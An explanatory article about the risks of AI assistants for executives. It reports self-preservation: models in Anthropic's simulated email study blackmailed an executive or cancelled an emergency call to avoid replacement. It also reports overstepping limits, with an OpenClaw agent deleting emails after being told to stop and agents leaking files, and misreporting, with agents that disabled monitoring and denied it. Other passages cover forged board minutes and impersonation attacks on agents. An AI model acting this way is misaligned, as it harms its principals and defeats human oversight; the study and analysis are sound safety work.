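An AI assistant can also do damage when nobody has tricked it or stolen its login. In February 2026, an assistant deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to a Meta executive who had told it to ask first. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, AI models handling a fictional company's email tried to blackmail the executive who was about to replace them. The deletion better indicates what can go wrong in ordinary use. The blackmail happened only in simulations, but it shows what an assistant could do with the secrets in an executive's mailbox.

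### How Summer Yue lost her emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, worked on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, the free assistant in the BreachForums advertisement, on a Mac mini. It worked well for weeks on what she called a "toy" inbox, and then she gave it her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so.

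The real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that text has to include the user's instructions, the emails the agent has opened and a record of its earlier steps. When the space fills up, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. The agent could still delete emails, and it apparently still had the job of clearing the inbox.

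At 6:00 p.m. Yue messaged the agent to ask what it was doing. It was running commands to find and delete email, and it labelled one of them a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. She told it at 6:01 not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capital letters. Futurism's *Safety Last* shows that the agent kept issuing commands between her messages, including one to loop until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process on it.

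The agent later said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so a user can usually reverse this kind of mistake.

Tom's Hardware reported that other users told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop". None of her messages in the screenshot was just that word, which may be why they didn't work. An executive rushing to stop an assistant is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a button that cuts off its access would be safer.

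Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and she wasn't sure it was the whole explanation. When a user suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

She called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Her trial was sensible, but it couldn't have revealed this fault if the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A company that tests an assistant on a quiet mailbox and then gives it to a chief executive who receives 140 emails a night could make the same mistake.

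### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

When Yue told the agent to wait, she added a sentence to the text that the model reads. That sentence could protect her emails only if, every time the model chose its next action, the sentence was still in the text, the model interpreted it as she meant it, and the model gave it priority over everything else there. Compaction can remove the sentence, and a stranger's hidden text can override it.

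Google can issue an access token that lets a program read email but not change it. Google's own systems enforce that limit, so it doesn't depend on what the model has read or remembered. With such a token, Yue's agent could still have read her inbox and suggested what to delete, but its delete commands would have failed.

The drawback is that Yue would have had to delete the emails herself. As a compromise, an ordinary program between the model and the mailbox could hold each deletion until the user presses a button. This works only if the agent can't press the button itself, which an agent in the user's own browser session might be able to do. Before choosing a product, an executive should find out whether the program stops every important action for approval or the model decides when to ask. If the model decides, approval depends on the model following an instruction to ask.

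After the incident, the agent told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show her a plan and get her approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a sentence in a chat, because the software can load it again. But it is still text, and the model can misread it or fail to follow it.

The assistant's $10,000 purchase limit at the imaginary manufacturer was also only an instruction. The assistant exceeded the limit after misreading a note, but it could also have done so if compaction had removed the instruction. The company could enforce the limit by giving the assistant its own login and setting the limit in the finance system.

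However, permissions are crude. A $10,000 limit won't stop a foolish $9,000 purchase, so the assistant still needs instructions to guide its judgement within its permissions.

Many people give an assistant far more access than they would give a new employee, because it can do more that way. Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. The site quotes technology editor James Wilson as saying that far too many users install OpenClaw on their own devices without isolating it from their other files and accounts.

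### The blackmail experiment

Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction. In Anthropic's experiment, some models still had a clear instruction in front of them and disobeyed it.

The experiment grew out of a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In the test, Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if the company replaced it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. A month later Anthropic published a larger study of what it called "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent, without being asked to, acts against its own organisation to preserve itself or achieve a goal.

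The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, the model handled all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and could send messages without approval. Some versions also gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair, and that he would wipe the model at five that afternoon and its replacement had different goals. Nobody suggested using the affair against him. In one run, Claude wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

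A more extreme version tested whether a model would let the executive die. A faulty door traps him in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The table shows how often models resorted to blackmail and how often they cancelled the call in 100 runs. The blackmail figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last column come from Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*. The other blackmail figures come from VentureBeat.

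| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

These results are for models from early 2025 and are now out of date. The 79% to 96% range also doesn't cover all 16 models, although people often quote it as if it did. Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario highly unrealistic, and the models varied more in it than the table shows. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the call, and GPT-4.5 did so in only 7% of runs. VentureBeat therefore goes too far in concluding that AI systems lack fundamental ethical limits when their existence or goals are at stake.

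### What made blackmail more or less likely

The researchers varied the scenario to find the cause of the behaviour. In one version, the replacement had the same goals as the current model, so replacement did not threaten those goals. Some models still blackmailed the executive, and a few wrote that self-preservation was critical or that they distrusted the replacement. In another version, nobody threatened to replace the model, but the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was therefore enough by itself to cause harm.

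Some models did damage without making a threat. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, posing as an automated system and falsely claiming that company policy required it to tell her. Johnson would have had no chance to prevent this by giving in, and he might have blamed the email on clumsy software rather than suspecting sabotage.

The researchers also gave the models explicit orders, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, and blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs. Compaction can't explain the remaining cases, because the orders were still in the model's text. A program that blocked unapproved messages would have stopped the blackmail whether or not the model followed its orders.

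In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

This could mean that safety tests make models look better than they are, because a model that recognises a test behaves well. But the researchers didn't control which runs produced which statement. The same line of reasoning may have led the model both to take the situation seriously and to make the threat. A model's statements about its situation are also uncertain evidence of what drives its behaviour.

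A later experiment points the other way, at least for a different model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, March 2026) reports on a simplified version of the scenario, in which the model answered a set of emails in a single step. When the instructions added that colleagues trusted the model and that it was not being tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of blackmail and other coercion fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The experiment shows that a few sentences of background can change the result a great deal, but not which statement made the difference, because Hryszko added both at once.

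### Was the test too contrived?

The most common objection is that the researchers gave the models almost no choice. Anthropic agreed that it had deliberately closed off the ethical options, but said that models generally preferred them when available. A 2025 study by Gomez, described by Hryszko, supports this. When ten models were given a way to take their concerns to someone outside the situation, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Two models still used sensitive information to apply pressure even when nothing threatened them or their goals.

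Anthropic's scenario also put the affair and the planned replacement close together in a mailbox with little else in it. The company acknowledged that this might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. In a real mailbox, the two facts might be months apart among thousands of newsletters and meeting invitations, but an assistant with a good search tool or a long memory could still connect them.

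Perhaps, then, the models were just continuing a story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later took a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why*, arguing that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This helps explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't protect an executive whose assistant mistook a real crisis for fiction and sent a real threatening email.

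Some critics went further and questioned whether blackmail was even wrong in such an extreme scenario. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi attributes a similar view to the blogger Nostalgebraist. He sides with Anthropic, which replied that it still wouldn't want Claude to blackmail anyone. Anthropic's position is safer for an executive's assistant, because an assistant willing to blackmail for a good cause might be wrong about whether the cause is good, and nobody can check its judgement before it sends the threat.

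Anthropic also had a reason to choose a dramatic scenario. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as saying that the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. This is another reason not to treat the results as typical of everyday office use, though it doesn't make them false.

### What later models do

Newer Claude models do much better on this test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluations. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero.

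Kutasov and colleagues blame the earlier failures mainly on a gap in safety training. Anthropic had done most of Claude 4's safety training on ordinary chats, in which the model didn't use tools or act on its own. When it had to act as an agent, it fell back on patterns from the general text it had learned from before that training.

Training Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which an AI refuses to do harm reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests that included blackmail. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best refusal examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs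 cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A score of zero can still be misleading, because Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and their low scores are partly a result of that training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Opus 4.5 might take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

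There is less evidence about other companies' models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes 48 runs with four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The runs were split evenly between the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. No model took the harmful action, although many of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model had finished refusing. *Narration-of-Thought* suggests that the scenarios have been public for so long that companies now train their models to refuse them.

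The sample is also small. A model that blackmailed someone in 5% of runs would still have about a 29% chance of producing no blackmail in 24 runs (0.95^24).

Hryszko's experiment, which used older models, shows how much the setting matters. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or other coercion in 2% of runs. In Anthropic's version, it used blackmail alone in 96%. In Hryszko's experiment, Grok-4 used blackmail or other coercion in 5.5% of runs, and GPT-4o never did. Hryszko suggests that companies may have added safeguards since 2025, but the simpler scenario could also explain much of the difference.

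Some of the original researchers wrote new scenarios to find failures that models haven't been trained for, and tested models from six companies (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one simulation, an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in one run, first helped him send investors a misleading notice, then found more evidence and leaked facts from his files to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away.

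Many people would sympathise with the agent because the founder was deceiving his investors. But an assistant that had misread the accounts could send the same warning about an honest executive, who couldn't retract it. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused to help any further and done nothing else.

In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment it objected to. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team what they had done. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models or estimate real-world risk, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

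### What an assistant could do with an executive's secrets

Anthropic's experiment shows that access to an executive's secrets can become dangerous without an outside attacker. To blackmail Johnson, the model only had to read about the affair and the planned wipe, and be able to send an email. An executive's assistant usually needs to read private information and send email for its ordinary work.

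Removing the assistant's power to send email would weaken the threat considerably. An assistant that could only write a morning briefing might still include a threat, but it couldn't carry it out by emailing anyone's spouse. Restricting what the assistant can read also helps. The researchers recommend giving an AI agent only the information its job requires, as a company would with an employee. For a chief executive, this could mean keeping personal mail, legal advice and complaints about staff in a separate mailbox that the assistant can't open.

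These limits also protect other people from the executive. In one of the 2026 simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The assistant had again found a damaging secret that it didn't need for any legitimate task, though this time it wasn't protecting itself.

The experiment can't show how often an assistant would blackmail anyone in real use. Anthropic measured how often the assistant chose blackmail in a situation built for the test, but not how often such situations arise. If one assistant in 100,000 ever faced something similar, even a 96% blackmail rate would mean roughly one case per 100,000 assistants.

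In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely prevented AI systems in use at the time from taking these harmful actions. That was reasonable in June 2025, but it depended on the systems' limited permissions rather than on how they were inclined to behave. OpenClaw came out five months later, and many of its users gave it access to nearly everything.

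Since then, at least one agent has tried to coerce someone in real life. Lynch and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it. This wasn't blackmail, because the agent didn't threaten to reveal a secret, but an agent with access to the volunteer's mailbox would have had much more to publish.

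According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its own agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. Like Yue's agent, these agents had enough access to do something nobody had asked for.

An executive who decides to replace an assistant will probably discuss the decision by email, and the old assistant will probably read it. Current models are unlikely to respond with blackmail, but revoking the old assistant's access before the discussion starts takes almost no effort.

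## Forged board minutes: whose orders an assistant follows

Summer Yue's agent kept going after the one person entitled to stop it told it to stop. Agents also make the opposite mistake and obey people who have no authority over them. In late 2025 a Wall Street Journal journalist showed forged board minutes to two AI agents running a snack shop, and they made everything in it free. One of the agents was responsible for approving or refusing other people's requests, a job that executives may now give an assistant.

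### A shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In 2025 they put an agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things below cost, particularly tungsten cubes.

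Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got newer models, a customer database and a constant view of what each item had cost. It also got a boss, a second AI agent that set sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon's founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they told this agent to put profit first because Claudius tended to say yes to anyone who wanted something for free.

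The new agent needed a name, so Claudius held a vote. One man convinced it that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion, which gave him 164,000 votes. A colleague named Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for it, then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic, which calls him an "imposter CEO", had to take back control and give the job to the AI agent, now named Seymour Cash. In the founders' version, the human winner had argued that the vote was about the job itself, and he resigned the next day.

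Claudius should have checked the votes, but even honest votes wouldn't have made Mihir chief executive, because the organisers had asked staff to choose a name and nobody had given staff the power to fill the post.

### What the AI approver approved

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale.

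Cash's high approval rate was a problem because the requests were for the generosity that Cash was there to prevent. Approving nearly everything would have been fine if the requests had been sensible. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash. Cash may not have caused all of the fall in discounts either, because Anthropic also improved Claudius's instructions and the staff grew tired of haggling.

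Anthropic wrote that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem, and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

Petersson and Backlund describe how Cash became less strict over time. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would allow an exception, and after enough messages the two would agree about everything. Some nights they chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Petersson suspects that both were still basically helpful assistants, and that after hours of talking to each other, their context contained little else.

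Anthropic doesn't report trying a different model as chief executive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of long conversations. Another company's model might have given in to the same hard-luck stories. Still, a company could easily recreate this arrangement by buying the same AI product for both the staff who make requests and the executive who approves them. It shouldn't count the second agent's approval as an independent check, because two agents that make the same mistakes protect it little better than one.

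A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Because Clothius took over part of Claudius's work and did not review Claudius's decisions, its success is a reason to give agents separate jobs but little evidence about whether one agent can supervise another. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer.

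### The coup at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent the Wall Street Journal's newsroom an AI-run vending machine. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes what nearly 70 journalists did to it.

For the first week the machine ran the older version, with Claudius working alone. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, probably because the Journal returned the PlayStation. A human had to approve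 every purchase that week, but she was one of the journalists in the experiment.

In the second week Anthropic brought in a newer model and Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 on its own. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices.

Then Long produced a document purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She also posted board minutes that named colleagues on Slack as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and all for-profit sales.

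Both agents reacted well at first. Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and looked like an attempt to usurp its authority. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should accept no orders until then. After they discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again. The article mentions no confirmation from anyone.

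Cash's test was also weaker than it looked. One of the four colleagues was "Rob", presumably the Rob Barry who had invented a company rule the week before. If Cash took the names from the minutes, the forger had chosen the people who could vouch for her. Anthropic and Andon Labs had given Cash its job and could have settled the matter with one message, but in the exchange that the Wall Street Journal printed, neither agent suggested asking them.

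Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius might have accumulated too much text and lost track of its goals and rules, much as Yue suspected her agent had. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, said this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use. Anthropic hadn't trained a model for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation.

These are good reasons not to judge current products by the shop. But its design was still weak, because the agents' beliefs about who was in charge determined the prices. If the shop's software had refused any price below cost, Long would have had to pay for her snacks even if she convinced both agents that the board was real.

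### Six agents and twenty researchers

Long had to argue for hours on her first attempt, but other agents have obeyed strangers with much less persuasion. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a computer it could control and access to Discord, a messaging service. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The table shows how agents treated people who were not their owners.

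| What the non-owner did | How the agent responded |
|---|---|
| Claimed an urgent deadline and asked for a list of emails | Sent 124 records, then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the person asking |
| Asked for the Social Security number in an email | Refused |
| Asked for the whole email | Sent it, including the number and bank details |
| Asked for an email with a forged sender address | Refused |
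| Asked it to alter a stored email on the server | Refused |
| Posted fake administrator commands | Refused, because "fake authority tags don't grant authority" |
| Took the owner's display name in the same channel | Refused after noticing that the account ID was wrong |
| Took the owner's display name in a new private channel | Deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access |

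The agents mostly refused requests that looked harmful, whoever made them, but they were much worse at spotting harmless-looking requests from people with no right to make them. This is a serious weakness in an executive's assistant, because a request to forward a file or approve an invoice usually looks harmless, and whether to comply depends mainly on who is asking.

One of the attacks closely resembles the forged minutes. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules and a list of banned members. Ash then tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the server. An executive's assistant would have the same problem if its notes included an instruction to follow the approval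 policy in a shared folder, because anyone who could edit that file could raise the spending limit.

Some of the refusals were also less impressive than they seemed. A researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story. But they confirmed it was false by messaging the owner's Discord account, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. They also refused every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who had lost the account would have had no way to regain access.

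Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents do not reliably understand whom they serve or what they owe to everyone else, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. Shapira's team was looking for failures and did not measure how often they occur. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had far more control over their computers than a careful company would allow.

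### How to judge an order

Chen and colleagues list three things an assistant must establish before it acts: which principal it represents, whether an instruction is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within what the principal authorised. For an order that arrives by message, this means finding out who sent it, whether that person has the authority they claim, and whether that authority covers the action.

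Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary manufacturer is on a long flight. The assistant receives an email from the finance director's account with board minutes attached. According to the minutes, the finance director may use the chief executive's $250,000 approval limit until Monday. The email asks the assistant to approve a $180,000 steel order and to change the supplier's bank details.

The company's login system can identify the sender's account more reliably than the assistant can by reading the message. The check should use the account's fixed ID, since anyone can copy a display name. If an intruder may have stolen the account, someone also has to phone the finance director on a known number. At the Journal, though, Long posted the minutes under her own name, so confirming the sender's identity would not have solved the problem.

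It is harder to find out whether the finance director holds this power. The minutes, like anything else the sender supplies, are only a claim that he or she does. The assistant needs to check a record that the sender can't change, such as the list of approval limits kept by the company secretary, the officer responsible for board records. If the list doesn't show the change, the assistant should wait.

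If a language model invents its own way to verify a user, the check may be worthless. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a user who claims to be a model's developer. The model correctly answers that it can't verify this, but when the user asks it to make up a test for developers, it writes the questions, marks the answers and declares the user verified. Knowing a lot about a system doesn't prove that someone has authority over it, just as knowing how boards work didn't make Long a board member.

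Even if the minutes are genuine, they only authorize the finance director to approve purchases, not to change a supplier's bank details. *AuthorityLens* (2026) offers a way to record such limits by listing, for each person or agent, the operations and binding decisions they may carry out, the resources these apply to and any approvals they need. The chief executive needs an entry too, because the assistant shouldn't approve a $300,000 purchase on their behalf if their limit is $250,000.

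Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal from whom Claude takes instructions: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users. Claude should treat instructions in an email or document as information, not as commands. It should be wary of a user's message that claims without proof to come from the operator or Anthropic, but less wary if the message asks Claude to be more careful.

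Under these rules, the forged minutes would have had no authority over Claude, but they could still have misled it about who was in charge. The exception for caution is sensible for an unverified request to stop making payments. It is riskier for a message that suspends an approver, as Long's minutes did, because the suspension can seem prudent while removing a control. The constitution also doesn't settle which of two directors outranks the other, so the company has to tell the assistant.

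### Rules on paper and rules in use

The company's own documents may be wrong about whose orders to follow, because people often exercise authority differently from how the rules describe. Goldman Sachs's New York team took Scott Mead's transfer orders from his secretary, and at FACC one employee made payments that required two people. In Project Vend, every financial decision needed Cash's approval, but Cash approved most of Claudius's requests.

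*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that human judgement has quietly made up for such gaps, and that AI agents remove that judgement. An experienced accounts clerk may know that the plant manager can order spare parts by phone during a breakdown, although no policy allows it, but would be suspicious if the manager ordered a car that way. Shariff proposes comparing decision logs with the written rules and scoring how far they diverge. He has not yet tested the method, but a company could usefully make the comparison before it gives an assistant any power to approve.

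An assistant that follows only the written rules would block the spare parts, and people would soon look for a way around it. If it learned from the mailbox instead, it would pick up the company's bad habits as well as its useful ones. At FACC it might have learned that one person's word was enough. It would be safer for the company to write down the exceptions it wants to keep and have the assistant refer everything else to a person.

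Software settings can also change who decides, even when the written policy stays the same. *AuthorityLens* points out that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can ask for approval, approve actions itself or work with full access, and that authority can differ fundamentally between these modes. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode was on as well as what the policy says.

### What newer models do

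Andon's founders say the shop works better with recent models. Claudius is less likely to quote prices that are too low, and Cash now runs new projects while Claudius handles daily requests. But when Cash once told Claudius to leave a purchase alone, Claudius was already at the checkout and completed it before reading the message.

Identity checks were still a weak point in June 2026, when the security company Varonis tested an OpenClaw email agent with phishing messages for *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). The agent spotted malicious links, according to Creative Collaboration's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* (2026). However, after a single email from an impersonator, it handed over cloud credentials and the records of 247 customers, all invented for the test. Like the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, it was better at recognising dangerous content than at checking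 who sent a request.

The largest recent study tests whether agents stay within an order from their real principal. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in various set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something its principal had not authorised. In one task, an agent that was supposed to consult a programming forum posted the user's sensitive code there.

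Zhang and colleagues modelled their tasks on known failures and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so they go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The study's internal comparisons are more useful. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

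Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the principal before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, its software and the subject of the task, but agents may have asked more often in cases that were easier to get right. They asked in only 31.8% of runs. The simulated principal also answered every question and refused any proposal that went beyond the task, which a chief executive on a long flight can't do.

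## Meta's chief-executive agent and the concentration of power

Even an executive AI assistant that nobody could deceive with a forged order would carry a risk, because it might replace people who would have objected to what the leader really wants. The best-known executive AI assistant is at Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent" to help him do his job.

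### What is known about the agent

The Journal's information came from one unnamed person familiar with the project. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, the agent was still in development but was already getting Zuckerberg answers he would normally have to get through layers of people. Meta did not immediately respond to Zillman's questions about the agent, according to *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (2026).

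The agent therefore had one of the five powers, reading, and probably a second, choosing what the executive sees, since any program that fetches an answer selects what goes into it. Nobody has reported that it can send messages, approve spending or sign. The public also doesn't know which systems it searches, which model it runs on, who maintains it, or whether employees can find out that it has read their files.

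Little has come out about the CEO agent since. In April the Financial Times reported on a second project, an animated AI version of Zuckerberg that could talk to employees and give them feedback. The Irish Times' reprint, *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), describes the project as at an early stage and separate from the CEO agent. In September the Northwestern University professors Ottino and Uzzi (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* that Zuckerberg had been using the CEO agent, but they added nothing about how it works. The same month, in an interview for Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, Zuckerberg described using Muse, Meta's public agent, for baking projects with his daughter and for criticism of his martial arts training.

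If both of Meta's projects worked, Zuckerberg could learn what an employee was doing from one program and give the employee feedback through another, without either of them talking to the other or to any manager between them. This is a guess about where the projects could lead, and most companies are far from it. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in four countries, nearly 70% of whom used AI at work for less than an hour a week.

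### What staff can do that an agent may not

Layers of staff are expensive and slow, but they also give several people the chance to question, delay or refuse an order, resign over it, or report it to someone outside. These informal checks matter more at Meta than at most companies because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Meta's staff used several of these options in 2026. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that Zuckerberg and senior executives drew up Project OT in January, a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. The plan would also have removed layers of middle management, with each unit head overseeing 30 to 50 people, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Nobody has reported that the CEO agent was part of Project OT, although the agent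 fits the aim of flattening teams that Zuckerberg described to investors that January (Small, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an ‘AI Chief of Staff’*).

Employees posted many complaints on the internal network, and some confronted the chief technology officer. On 19 May, hours before a first round of about 8,000 layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026) notes that Reuters could not establish what changed his mind. The staff's objections are one possible explanation, but the agents were also producing less than Meta had hoped, and some investors were unhappy about its spending on AI. Meta said it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

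There is better evidence that staff acted as a check by disclosing what they knew. Reuters worked from scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and spoke to more than 20 people who knew the company. The public learned about the plan because people who had seen it were willing to talk. If Zuckerberg had prepared it with an agent and two advisers, far fewer people could have disclosed it.

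Project OT was not necessarily improper, since a company may lawfully reorganise itself. The accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows what can happen when an order is illegal. In late 2000 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had accounting staff make false entries to improve the company's results. Two of them, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, objected and drafted letters of resignation, but Sullivan talked them into staying and they went on making the entries. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began examining the accounts. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work, but she went to the board's audit committee. That June the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses.

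Vinson and Normand were a poor check on Sullivan because they disapproved of the entries but made them anyway. Still, they knew what had happened, and Vinson later testified in court. An agent with access to the ledger could have made the same entries without persuasion, and there would have been two fewer witnesses.

### How many people have to agree

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument about whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could seize power with very little help. The danger would be greatest if those systems were loyal to the leader personally rather than to the law or the institution.

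Anthropic makes the same point in Claude's constitution. It writes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed "many human hands", including those of soldiers, officials and employees, and that replacing those hands with AI might remove an important check.

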